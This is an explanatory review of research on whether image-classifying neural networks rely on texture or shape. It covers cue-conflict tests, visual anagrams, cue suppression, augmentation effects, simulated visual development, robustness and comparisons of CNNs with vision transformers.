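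These visual anagrams come from a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. At each step, the model estimates how to make the current image look more like a wolf. It also rearranges the image's pieces and estimates how to make that version look more like an elephant. It then puts the second estimate back into the original order, adds it to the first and takes the next step. After many steps, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

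The test has 72 pairs drawn from nine animal categories. A network gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both images correctly, which random guessing would achieve one time in 81. The score is absolute, so a network cannot raise it just by getting worse at texture.

ResNet-50 got both images right in 12 of the 72 pairs, or 16.7%. The best networks, which had different architectures and training, got both right in more than three quarters of the pairs. Doshi and colleagues also checked whether the seams between pieces might reveal the answer. BagNets, which can use only small patches, could use such clues, but the three tested solved only one, two and four pairs.

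Training on stylized images, adversarial training and a method that silences all but the most active units in each layer each raised the shape-bias score considerably but had at most a modest effect on the anagram score. Across the 86 networks, the two scores had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. The anagram score predicted robustness to noise better than the shape-bias score did, with a correlation of 0.81 against 0.62. The networks also differ in size and training data, so this correlation does not show that using the arrangement of parts makes a network robust.

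A low anagram score has more than one possible cause. The images resemble paintings in black on grey, and a network trained only on photographs may score poorly because the style is unfamiliar. The scoring also considers only the nine animal categories, so it discards other answers, as the original test does. The anagrams cannot show whether a network uses small shapes, such as an ear or a beak, because these can remain intact within a piece.

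### Removing one cue at a time

All these tests use artificial images. Burgert and colleagues instead measured how much networks rely on each cue in ordinary photographs. They took 50 ImageNet pictures in each of the 16 categories, mostly the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and suppressed one cue at a time.

They used a bilateral filter to remove texture. It replaces each pixel with an average of nearby pixels of similar colour, which smooths fur or brickwork but keeps strong edges. To disrupt shape, they cut the photograph into a grid of squares and shuffled them. They describe a three-by-three grid as suppressing global shape (the object's overall form) and a six-by-six grid as suppressing local shape (its parts and contours).

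Twenty people classified the same images. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs.

| Suppressed cue | Method | People | Standard ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape | Shuffle a 3×3 grid | 96.5% | 83.2% |
| Local shape | Shuffle a 6×6 grid | 76.3% | 27.6% |
| Texture | Bilateral filter | 97.9% | 79.5% |
| Colour | Convert to greyscale | 99.9% | 92.4% |

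Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. They suggest that the stylized images contained fragments of chairs and bottles, so results attributed to texture may have reflected the same reliance on local shape. Part of the disagreement is therefore about definitions, because they count a beak or a bottle's neck as local shape, but it can count as texture in the original test.

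Burgert's team also objected to the 16 icons on the original response screen, which were silhouettes. A person who saw both a cat's outline and elephant skin might have clicked on the cat because its icon resembled the outline. Tartaglini and colleagues had raised the same possibility in 2022. In their own experiment, Burgert's team used written category names in alphabetical order and added a "not clear" button.

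The objection is plausible but untested, since neither group repeated the conflict experiment with words in place of icons. The original control experiment counts somewhat against it, because people told to report texture, who had a reason to treat the icons merely as labels, still often chose the shape. But the icons may have interfered there too. They probably don't explain the whole gap between people's 95.9% and ResNet-50's 22.1%, but they may have widened it.

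Several checks support the suppression results. Burgert's team counted a network's answer only if it gave the category a probability above 0.5. When they accepted the most probable category instead, the order stayed the same: ResNet-50's accuracy was 84% without texture and 36% without local shape. The order also held for 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. But on that broader set, the network kept on average only 62% of its accuracy without texture, so texture matters more there than on the 800 selected photographs.

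The shuffling is the weakest part of the method, because it creates false edges wherever two unrelated squares meet. Burgert and colleagues tested this by drawing the seams from a shuffled picture onto the unshuffled original. With an eight-by-eight grid, the seams alone reduced ResNet-50 to 54% of its original accuracy, and full shuffling reduced it to 7%. The false edges therefore cause a substantial loss, though not all of it.

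People's performance also fell far more with the six-by-six shuffle than with any other change. Either people too rely most on local shape, or the shuffle does more damage. The team's measurements support the second explanation. On 800 photographs, a bilateral filter with nearly the same settings left about 52% of the texture, while the shuffle left about 18% of the shape.

### Matching the damage

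For their July 2026 reply, Jiang and colleagues needed a common scale for the damage each change does to a picture. The existing measures of texture and shape do not provide one because they compare a picture with its original point by point. Moving a photograph five pixels to one side, for example, sharply lowers its shape measure, although the object remains just as easy to recognise.

Their alternative is the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), which estimates how much harder the categories become to tell apart when the pictures are altered. They describe each picture by a long list of numbers recording its coarse and fine detail, for each colour and for regions of different sizes. They call these numbers handcrafted features because the rules for calculating them are fixed in advance. Using 800 unaltered photographs, they find up to 15 combinations of the numbers that best separate the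 16 categories. The values of these combinations for a picture are the coordinates of a point z_i, and they calculate the points for altered pictures in the same way.

Let μ_k be the average point of category k, n_k its number of pictures and μ the average of all pictures. Two sums describe how the points lie:

S_B = Σ_k n_k × ‖μ_k − μ‖² (the spread between categories)

S_W = Σ_k Σ_(i in k) ‖z_i − μ_k‖² (the spread within categories)

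Their ratio J = S_B ÷ S_W measures how separable the categories are (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). The index compares this ratio before and after the change:

SDI = 1 − J_altered ÷ J_clean

Suppose two cats lie at 0 and 2 on a line and two dogs at 8 and 10. The category averages are 1 and 9 and the overall average is 5, so S_B = 64, S_W = 4 and J = 16. If blurring moves the cats to 2 and 4 and the dogs to 6 and 8, S_B falls to 16 while S_W stays at 4, so J = 4. The SDI is 1 − 4/16 = 0.75, meaning that blurring removed three quarters of the original separability.

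Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with Gaussian blur, which averages neighbouring pixels whatever their colour. They replaced the shuffling with grid distortion, which stretches and bends the picture without cutting it. They applied each at many strengths, calculated the SDI each time and compared accuracy at similar SDI values. All five CNNs lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion, which the researchers interpreted as stronger reliance on texture.

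Matching how much separability the two manipulations destroy can reverse a conclusion, as an invented example shows. Suppose shuffling destroys 90% of the separability and a network loses 70% of its accuracy, while smoothing destroys 10% and the network loses 20%. Shape then looks more important than texture. But if the experimenter weakens the shuffling until it also destroys 10%, and the network then loses 5% of its accuracy, texture looks more important.

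This was not the only thing that changed between the two studies, however. At one representative setting of each method, before any matching, the five CNNs kept these shares of their accuracy:

| | Under blur | Under distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 72.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4% | 74.5% |
| EfficientNet | 75.5% | 72.7% |
| InceptionV3 | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0% | 72.1% |

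Four of the five networks already lost more from blur before matching, which reversed the order only for EfficientNet. For ResNet-50, the contrast with the earlier 80% and 28% must come largely from the new ways of altering the pictures. Replacing the shuffling probably matters most, since Burgert and colleagues had also tried Gaussian blur, and had tried rotating the squares instead of shuffling them, and found broadly the same pattern as before.

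Neither replacement fully separates shape from surface detail. Gaussian blur weakens edges as well as surface detail, so some of the accuracy lost under blur may be due to lost shape. At the setting in the table, blur reduced one measure of shape to 57% of its original value. Burgert's team had preferred the bilateral filter because it kept 86% on that measure. Distortion keeps neighbouring parts together, so a bent cat still has its ears on its head, and a network that stays accurate on distorted images may still depend on shape.

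The SDI has weaknesses too. Its features record detail at fixed places in the picture, so distortion can change them by moving things, even if the object is still easy to recognise. If the SDI overstates the damage from distortion as a result, matching on it pairs a mild distortion with a severe blur, and blur will look worse whatever the network relies on. The researchers also fitted the space to the same 800 photographs that supply J_clean, after reducing each picture to as many as 512 numbers. With so many numbers and only 50 pictures per category, some of the separation between categories is probably accidental, and almost any disturbance would reduce it.

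Jiang and colleagues tried three other formulas for the distance between categories and found broadly similar trends, but changing the formula doesn't test whether those trends depend on the choice of features. They limit their conclusion to the alterations, networks, photographs and features they used. Their result shows that the case for shape reliance depends on the method, but it doesn't show that networks generally rely on texture.

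### What each measure can support

The table sets out the results for ImageNet-trained ResNet-50s.

| Measure | Result | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Stylized images (Geirhos and colleagues) | 22% shape-bias score | A claim about which cue wins when a foreign texture covers object and background |
| White background (Tartaglini and colleagues) | Shape in slightly over half of trials | A claim about how far that outcome depends on the background |
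| Separate cues (Kim and colleagues) | Texture preference of 0.49 | A comparison of how well networks recognise contours and surfaces shown alone |
| Visual anagrams (Doshi and colleagues) | 12 of 72 pairs | A claim about the ability to use the arrangement of parts |
| Suppression (Burgert and colleagues) | 80% of accuracy kept after smoothing, 28% after shuffling | A claim about how much each particular alteration costs |
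| Matched suppression (Jiang and colleagues) | Less accuracy kept under blur than under distortion | The same kind of claim, adjusted by one estimate of damage |

The original finding still holds as a claim about preference. On the stylized images, standard CNNs usually follow texture and people usually follow shape, though the size of the gap depends on the images. We cannot tell from the score alone whether a network has become better at recognising shapes, or whether its accuracy on ordinary photographs comes from texture. The title of the suppression study, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, goes too far in the other direction, because that experiment never put texture and shape in conflict.

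## How far do data augmentation and training data decide the cue?

Geirhos and colleagues attributed the preference for texture to the ImageNet photographs. If they are right, changing the training images should make the same network follow shape, and a much milder change than repainting every picture might be enough. Hermann and colleagues tested this by varying one part of the training at a time.

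### Learning from shape labels and from texture labels

Shape might be harder than texture for a network made of small filters to learn. To test this, the researchers trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on conflict images, once with the shape labels and once with the texture labels, and compared how much data and training time each task needed.

The experiments used three sets of images: the 1,200 stylized images, 3,250 Navon figures, and damaged photographs in which the object counted as the shape and the type of damage, such as fog, counted as the texture. The Navon figures give the fairest comparison because both cues are letters, so a perfect learner could reach the same accuracy on either. Nobody knows how much of each cue survives in the stylized images. When Geirhos and colleagues told people to report the texture in those images, the participants were right only 14.2% of the time, compared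 with 6.25% for guessing.

On the Navon figures, both networks learned shape at least as accurately as texture, and AlexNet needed less data and less time to learn shape. A BagNet limited to 17-pixel patches learned texture better than shape, so the shape task seems to require information from across the image.

Hermann and colleagues concluded that the texture bias comes from training on ImageNet, not from the inductive bias of CNNs. The experiment shows that CNNs can easily learn shape when only shape predicts the label, but not what they would learn when texture predicts it too, so an inductive bias towards texture could still play a part.

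### Random crops

Data augmentation means altering the training images at random, so that the network rarely sees the same picture twice. In the usual ImageNet procedure, the program cuts a random rectangle out of each photograph and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. The rectangle covers between 8% and 100% of the photograph, with every size in that range equally likely. The average crop therefore covers 54% of the photograph, and 46% of crops cover less than half.

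When a training image is cropped, its label stays the same whatever the crop contains. A crop from a photograph of a cat might show only the flank. Crops often cut off part of the cat's outline, but nearly every crop that includes part of the cat includes some fur. Cropping can therefore make shape a less reliable cue than texture, even if both predict the label equally well in the complete photographs.

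To test this, the researchers trained four networks with random crops and again with a fixed crop from the centre of each photograph.

| | Shape-bias score, random crops | Shape-bias score, centre crops | ImageNet accuracy, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
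| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

All four networks' scores rose with centre crops. ResNet-50 gave more shape answers (16.3% of images, up from 11.7%) and fewer texture answers (41.1%, down from 48.4%). Centre crops also give the network less varied pictures, which might have affected the scores in some other way. But the score also rose when the researchers kept the crops random and raised their minimum size in steps from 8% to 64% of the photograph, though ImageNet accuracy fell. Random crops explain only part of the preference for texture, because all four networks still favoured texture with centre crops.

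### Colour distortion, blur and noise

Most photographs in large image collections show well-lit scenes, while people see objects in all kinds of light. Hermann and colleagues suspected that this lack of variety encourages networks to use texture. They trained ResNet-50 with six image alterations, applying each to a random half of the training images. Adding random noise to the pixels raised the shape-bias score from 19.5% to 30.7%. Distorting the colours raised it to 25.8%, blurring to 25.2%, and a filter that brings out edges to 24.8%. Rotating images by quarter turns left the score almost unchanged at 19.4%, and blanking out part of the image raised it only to 21.4%.

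This pattern makes sense if the alterations work by making texture less reliable. Noise and blur disrupt fine surface patterns, and colour distortion weakens the link between an object's colour and its label. Rotation leaves textures such as fur recognisable.

The researchers then combined the most effective changes. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. The last column gives accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings from the same 1,000 classes.

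| Training | Shape-bias score | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
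| + alterations to 75% of images | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The final network classifies images by shape more often than by texture, although it was not trained on stylized images. The number of shape answers more than tripled, so the score did not rise merely because the network became worse at recognising texture. Of all the steps, using larger crops raised the score most, by 12.6 points, though the steps might have contributed differently in another order.

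Colour distortion and blur did not reduce ImageNet accuracy, but the later steps together lowered it by 5.7 points. Some loss is expected if texture helps predict ImageNet labels. Accuracy on sketches stopped improving once the score reached 48.7%, although the last two steps raised the score by another 13.5 points.

Training settings matter too. In a separate experiment with 16 broad categories, ResNet-50 gave more shape answers when trained with a higher learning rate, which makes each training step change the weights more. Hermann and colleagues suggest that larger steps make training noisier, which may act like noise in the images.

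### Training objective and architecture

The labels might also encourage a network to use texture, for example to tell dog breeds apart. The researchers therefore tried self-supervised training, in which the network learns from pictures without class labels. They then froze the convolutional layers and trained only the later layers on ImageNet's labels, so the network could name objects.

In one version, the network learned to predict whether a picture had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This raised the shape-bias score from 29.8% to 47.0% for AlexNet and from 21.9% to 32.3% for ResNet-50. But nearly all of ResNet-50's gain came from recognising fewer textures: its texture answers fell from 48.2% to 29.8%, while its shape answers rose only from 13.5% to 14.2%. Another self-supervised method, which trains a network to treat altered copies of one picture as similar, lowered ResNet-50's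 score to 14.4%.

A ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR, a later method built on the same idea, scored 37.0%. SimCLR relies on heavy augmentation, so the researchers also trained a ResNet-50 on labelled images with the same augmentations. That network scored 40.4%, which suggests that the augmentation, rather than the absence of labels, had raised SimCLR's score.

Changing the architecture mostly had small effects. A version of ResNet-50 that replaced convolution with attention, the operation ViTs use to pass information between patches, scored 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%.

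Among 16 architectures trained with the same settings, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have higher shape-bias scores. In the augmentation experiments, by contrast, accuracy fell as the score rose. A better architecture can recognise more shapes while still using texture, whereas heavy augmentation makes a given architecture rely less on texture, even though texture helps it on ImageNet.

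### A simulated course of visual development

Babies are born with poor visual acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour perception, all of which improve with age. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks benefit from a similar progression. They combined measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and used them to degrade the training images, heavily at first and then gradually less.

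Blur stands for poor acuity. For an image w pixels wide and a viewer with acuity x, its width is

σ = 4 × (20/600) × w ÷ (100 × x)

A viewer with 20/600 vision has to stand 20 feet away to see what a person with normal (20/20) vision can see from 600 feet. In an image 100 pixels wide, 20/600 vision corresponds to a blur of 4 pixels and normal vision to a blur of about 0.13 pixels.

To simulate poor contrast sensitivity, the program splits the image into waves, from broad gradations of light and dark to fine ripples, and deletes those whose power is below a threshold:

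threshold = P_max × β × (1 − C_t) ÷ max(t/λ, 1)

P_max is the power of the strongest wave, t is the simulated age in months, and C_t is the contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1. The experimenter chooses β, which sets the initial threshold, and λ, which affects how fast the threshold falls. If β is 0.0001 and sensitivity is zero, the program deletes every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. When sensitivity is 1, the threshold is zero and the program deletes nothing.

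For colour, the program mixes each image with a grey copy and increases the original's share with age. Blur, contrast and colour change together as training proceeds. The tests always use undegraded images.

The researchers tried 48 combinations of settings on a set of 280,000 images and chose three: one that favoured shape, one that favoured accuracy, and one in between. They then used these on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ecoset had a median shape-bias score of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The accuracy setting raised the score to 70% and the accuracy to 65.0%. The intermediate setting raised the score to 83% but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and the shape setting raised the score to 90%. The shape setting also came close to human scores when the researchers trained on ImageNet, and the intermediate one raised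 the scores of eight other architectures, including ViTs.

The ordinary network's 34% is already higher than the 19.5% that Hermann and colleagues measured. Part of the difference is probably due to the ordinary network's training, which included blur and brightness changes and avoided very small crops, though the photographs also differed.

The researchers trained networks with every combination of the three kinds of degradation to find out which mattered. Contrast alone gave a score of 73%, blur alone 41%, and blur with colour 44%. All three together gave 85% in this experiment. The large effect of contrast was unexpected, because earlier studies of this kind had concentrated on blur. Lu and colleagues explain that the strongest broad waves carry an object's overall form, while weak ones carry mostly texture. If so, the contrast threshold removes much of the texture from the early training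 images, so the network has to begin with shape.

To test the effect of order, they trained other networks on the same range of degradations in shuffled order. The networks that went from poor to good vision gave more shape answers and fewer texture answers than the shuffled ones, mainly in the middle and later parts of training, so the order of the images has an effect beyond that of the images themselves.

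Lu and colleagues also found that a high shape-bias score did not guarantee success on a different test of shape, in which a scene such as a forest or a market also forms a hidden shape, such as a cat or a teapot. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified 8.7% of the hidden shapes. One trained on stylized images, which has a high shape-bias score, identified only 14.3%. The network trained with the shape setting identified 36.2%, and the one trained with the accuracy setting identified 16.4%.

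### Does shape bias make a network robust?

The networks with simulated development were also more accurate on damaged images. Under heavy noise, blur or bad weather, those trained with the intermediate setting were about twice as accurate as ordinary networks, and under damage such as compression they were three to four times as accurate. This appears to support Geirhos and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that shape bias makes networks robust. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025), which proposes training methods to protect networks against image damage, still repeats the claim that training on stylized images increased both shape bias and robustness.

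But these networks had trained on degraded images, which could have made them robust whichever cue they preferred. The networks trained with only one kind of degradation offer some support for this explanation. Training on blurred images helped mainly with blurred and compressed test images and did little against noise or bad weather. Training on low-contrast images helped with most kinds of damage, but it also raised the shape-bias score most, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of shape bias from the effect of training on degraded images.

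In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the effect of using shape from the effect of the variety that stylized images add. They trained networks on edge maps, which show an object's contours as white lines on black and so encourage the use of shape without adding that variety.

They trained an 18-layer ResNet on 20 ImageNet classes, using edge maps, stylized photographs and several combinations. They trained every network except the ordinary one on these special images first, then on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. All reached about 87% accuracy on undamaged photographs, so differences on damaged ones do not reflect differences in general ability. The table gives shape and texture answers on 100 conflict images, the shape-bias score calculated from them, and average accuracy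 over 15 kinds of damage.

| Special training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape-bias score | Accuracy on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

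The network trained on edge maps gave four times as many shape answers as the ordinary network, yet it was slightly less accurate on damaged images. The network trained on blended images had the highest accuracy but gave only 22 shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that varied styles make a network robust and that the increase in shape bias is a by-product.

The researchers judged shape bias by the number of shape answers, but the ratio of shape to texture answers gives a different ranking. The network trained on stylized photographs ranks first by ratio because it gave almost no texture answers. The comparison that matters most here, between edge maps and ordinary photographs, has the same result on both measures. One hundred conflict images is a small test, but the researchers found the same pattern with three other architectures. With ResNet-50, for instance, training on edge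 maps raised the number of shape answers from 65 to 164 out of 400, while accuracy on damaged images fell from 58.0% to 52.2%.

The experiment shows that a preference for shape is not enough to make a network robust. Learning shape some other way might still help, because white lines on black look very unlike a photograph, and a network may not learn from them how to find an object's outline in fog or noise.

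The researchers also kept the ordinary network's filters fixed and retrained only the numbers that rescale and shift each feature map. Retraining these on blurred images raised accuracy on blurred images from 43.0% to 77.3%. Using stylized images instead raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. The ordinary network apparently computes many of the features it needs for both tasks but gives them little weight. Changing the training images may therefore shift a network's preference without teaching it much new about shape.

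### Comparisons across many networks

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. Keeping the architecture fixed matters because a better architecture may improve both the score and robustness. The table shows six of them. DeepAugment and AugMix distort the training images in many random ways.

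| Training | Shape-bias score | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer standard recipe | 17% | 80.3% | 50.0% |
| Original recipe | 21% | 76.2% | 41.1% |
| DeepAugment | 39% | 76.7% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 52% | 75.8% | 59.5% |
| Strong adversarial training | 72% | 54.5% | 28.8% |
| Stylized images only | 81% | 60.2% | 39.8% |

The newer recipe made the network more robust but slightly lowered its shape-bias score. DeepAugment and AugMix raised both robustness and the score. Strong adversarial training raised the score to 72% but made the network much less accurate on damaged images. Kim and colleagues warn that a score can rise simply because a network has become worse at recognising texture.

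Across all 48 networks, a higher shape-bias score correlated with lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. Among the adversarially trained networks, performance on every type of test first rose and then fell as the score increased. Among the other networks, the score correlated moderately with accuracy on sketches, paintings and other renditions, but not with accuracy on damaged images. These correlations do not rule out some effect of shape bias, but choosing among these networks by score would often mean choosing a fragile one.

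Correlations are larger when the architectures differ. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, tested 43 classifiers, including CNNs, ViTs and models trained on both pictures and text. The rank correlation between shape-bias score and robustness was 0.79, where 1 would mean that both put the networks in the same order. Part of this correlation may arise because some architectures score higher on both.

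The researchers also measured how well each network did with only one cue. To keep mainly shape, they smoothed away surface detail while preserving strong edges. To keep mainly texture, they divided the picture into irregular cells and filled each with a random piece of the same picture. They then calculated

cue robustness = (accuracy on smoothed images + accuracy on shuffled images) ÷ (2 × accuracy on originals)

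A 101-layer ResNet got 32.6% of the smoothed images right, 84.8% of the shuffled ones and 98.9% of the originals, so its cue robustness was 0.59. Across the 43 networks, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.95 with robustness to other damage. So the most robust networks were good at using either cue when the other was weak, which a ratio of shape to texture cannot show. However, the comparison somewhat favours the new measure, because smoothed and shuffled images are themselves damaged.

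The result was different for segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a scene. Among 23 segmentation networks, a measure of the balance between shape and texture predicted robustness better than cue robustness did, on both street scenes and a broader collection. Heinert and colleagues infer that texture matters less for robustness in this task. A shape preference may therefore be more useful for locating objects than for naming them.

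These tests all use artificially damaged images. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, studied ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that networks confidently misclassify. They reported that over 90% of these photographs contain a texture other than the one the network most associates with the correct class, and concluded that texture bias explains the errors.

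The 90% figure cannot show that texture caused the errors, because their method infers each photograph's texture from the network's own output. They first recorded how a network classifies pictures of 56 kinds of texture, then assigned each photograph the texture whose typical classifications most resembled the network's output for that photograph. If the network mistakes an insect for a honeycomb, the method will tend to assign a honeycomb-like texture, whatever caused the mistake. The assigned textures are not arbitrary, though, since ten people who chose among four textures for ordinary ImageNet photographs agreed with the method 61% of the time.

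Among the ResNet-50s that Gavrikov and Keuper compared, however, only those with a strong preference for texture improved much on ImageNet-A. The best of them classified 16.7% of the photographs correctly and had a shape-bias score of just 17%.

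## How far do architecture, scale and language training decide the cue?

Hermann and colleagues found that changing the architecture mostly had small effects, but their experiments came before vision transformers were common. Since then, transformers, very large networks and image generators have reached much higher shape-bias scores, and some match people's. Most of these systems differ from ResNet-50 in training data as well as design, so the higher scores may not be due to the design.

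### Local filters and global attention

A typical CNN filter covers three by three positions, so a feature in the first layer depends on a square three pixels wide, one in the second layer on five pixels, and one in the third on seven. ResNets also shrink their feature maps, so their last layers combine information from the whole picture, but only after many rounds of local processing. A small filter can respond to fur wherever it appears, but only to short pieces of an outline.

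A ViT's patches are typically 16 pixels wide, so a picture 224 pixels wide has 196 of them. The network describes each patch by a list of numbers. In every layer, attention updates the description of patch i with a weighted sum over all the patches:

update_i = Σ_j a_ij × v_j

Here v_j is the information that patch j supplies. The network calculates each weight a_ij from the contents of patches i and j, and the weights for each patch i add up to 1. Even in the first layer, a patch showing a cat's ear can therefore receive information from a patch showing its tail.

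Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, suggest that a CNN's local connections can encourage it to classify by texture. They also note that attention can imitate convolution when each patch gives weight only to its neighbours. A patch 16 pixels wide can also contain plenty of texture. So although attention makes an object's overall shape easier to use, a ViT can still learn to rely on texture.

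### CNNs and transformers on conflict images

In 2021, Tuli and colleagues made one of the first direct comparisons, testing four ViTs and a ResNet-50 on the stylized images. All five had trained on the same photographs, from ImageNet and a larger version of it with about 21,000 classes. The ViTs had higher shape-bias scores, but the networks also differed in size and training recipe.

*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) compared networks of similar size. DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million weights, had a higher shape-bias score than a ResNet-50 with 23 million. But DeiT normally trains with heavy augmentation, which can raise the score by itself. When Naseer and colleagues trained DeiT-S on Stylized-ImageNet, they left out the augmentation because it made training unstable. That network scored 93%, compared with the 81% that Geirhos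 and colleagues had reported for ResNet-50, though its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet was only 52.5%.

*How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) comes closest to a fair test because it trained ResNet-50 and a small ViT on the same photographs with the same augmentations. It also tried penalising the networks during training for classifying altered copies of a picture differently. The penalty tended to raise both networks' scores, and both scored highest with random style transfer, but ResNet-50 stayed far below the ViT. So some of the gap remains when data and augmentation are equal.

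Attention may not be why transformers score higher. *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (2021) included MLP-Mixers, which also combine distant patches but use the same weights for every image. They scored about as high as many of the transformers. The transformers' scores varied widely. A tiny DeiT scored 29.4%, hardly more than ResNet-50's 26.2%, while a large ViT scored 55.4%.

A CNN can also match a transformer's shape-bias score without any new training. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) kept only the strongest 10% or 20% of a trained CNN's activations and set the rest to zero. The resulting shape-bias scores matched or exceeded those of the best ViTs. But the same method hardly helped on the anagram test, so networks with equal shape-bias scores may still differ in how much they use shape.

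More recently, Kim and colleagues found that ordinary transformers still mostly follow texture on the stylized images. Across all 1,000 classes, texture made up 73% of the shape and texture answers for a small ViT and 66% for a larger one, compared with about 81% for ResNet-50. They advise against using these figures to compare CNNs with transformers, because only the transformers were trained on mixtures of pictures. Two versions of Swin, a transformer that limits attention to small windows, had 76% and 79%, which fits the idea that long-range attention favours shape. But CMT-S, which builds convolutions into a transformer, had 68%.

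### Do networks and people fail on the same images?

Two classifiers with the same accuracy may fail on entirely different images. Error consistency measures how far their failures coincide, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. If the two are right on shares p₁ and p₂ of the images, then by chance they would both be right or both be wrong on a share

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If c_obs is the share on which this actually happens, then

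error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp) ÷ (1 − c_exp)

An error consistency of 0 means that two classifiers agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of images by chance. If they agree on 91%, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. On conflict images, a "right" answer is one that matches the shape.

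*Beyond accuracy* (2020) found that networks with higher shape-bias scores made errors more like people's on the conflict images. Error consistency with people rose from 0.066 for a network with a score of 20.5% to 0.195 for one with 81.4%. Tuli and colleagues' results were mixed. Their ViTs were more like people than ResNet-50 was in which images they got wrong, but ResNet-50's particular mistakes, such as calling a car a truck, were distributed more like people's. Further training on augmented images raised ResNet-50's shape-bias score but lowered its error consistency with people.

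Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues made a much larger comparison in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of unusual images, including sketches, silhouettes, noisy photographs and the stylized images. They then tested 52 networks on the same sets. The table shows six of the networks.

| Network | Training images | Accuracy on unusual images | Error consistency with people |
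|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| Small ViT | 1.3 million | 57.9% | 0.216 |
| ResNet-50 (BiT) | 14 million | 65.4% | 0.240 |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL) | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
| Noisy Student, a CNN | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| CLIP, with a ViT | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |

When trained on the same photographs, the small ViT was only two points more accurate than ResNet-50, whereas training on larger collections improved ResNet-50 by about ten points or more. A regression across all 52 networks showed a strong effect of dataset size on accuracy and no separate effect of using a transformer, although the benefit of more data depended on the architecture. For error consistency, transformers had a small separate advantage (p = 0.02), but the effect of dataset size was again clearer. Only five of the 52 networks were ordinary ViTs, so the regression could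 easily have missed a moderate effect.

CLIP had the highest error consistency with people. It learns to match pictures with their captions, and it classifies a picture by choosing the class name that fits best. To test whether better labels explained the result, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet relabelled with CLIP's answers, but this brought no improvement. A CLIP model built on a ResNet-50 also did poorly on the unusual images, so learning from captions was not enough on its own either.

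### Twenty-two billion parameters

The largest network in these comparisons is ViT-22B, from *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), with about a thousand times as many weights as DeiT-S. After training on about four billion images and then on ImageNet, one version had a shape-bias score of 87%, the highest for any vision model at the time.

A large ViT trained on 14 million images had scored 42%. ViT-22B had far more weights and far more training images, so its higher score cannot be attributed to size alone. *Exploring Corruption Robustness* found no relation between the number of weights and the score among much smaller networks.

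### Classifying with an image generator

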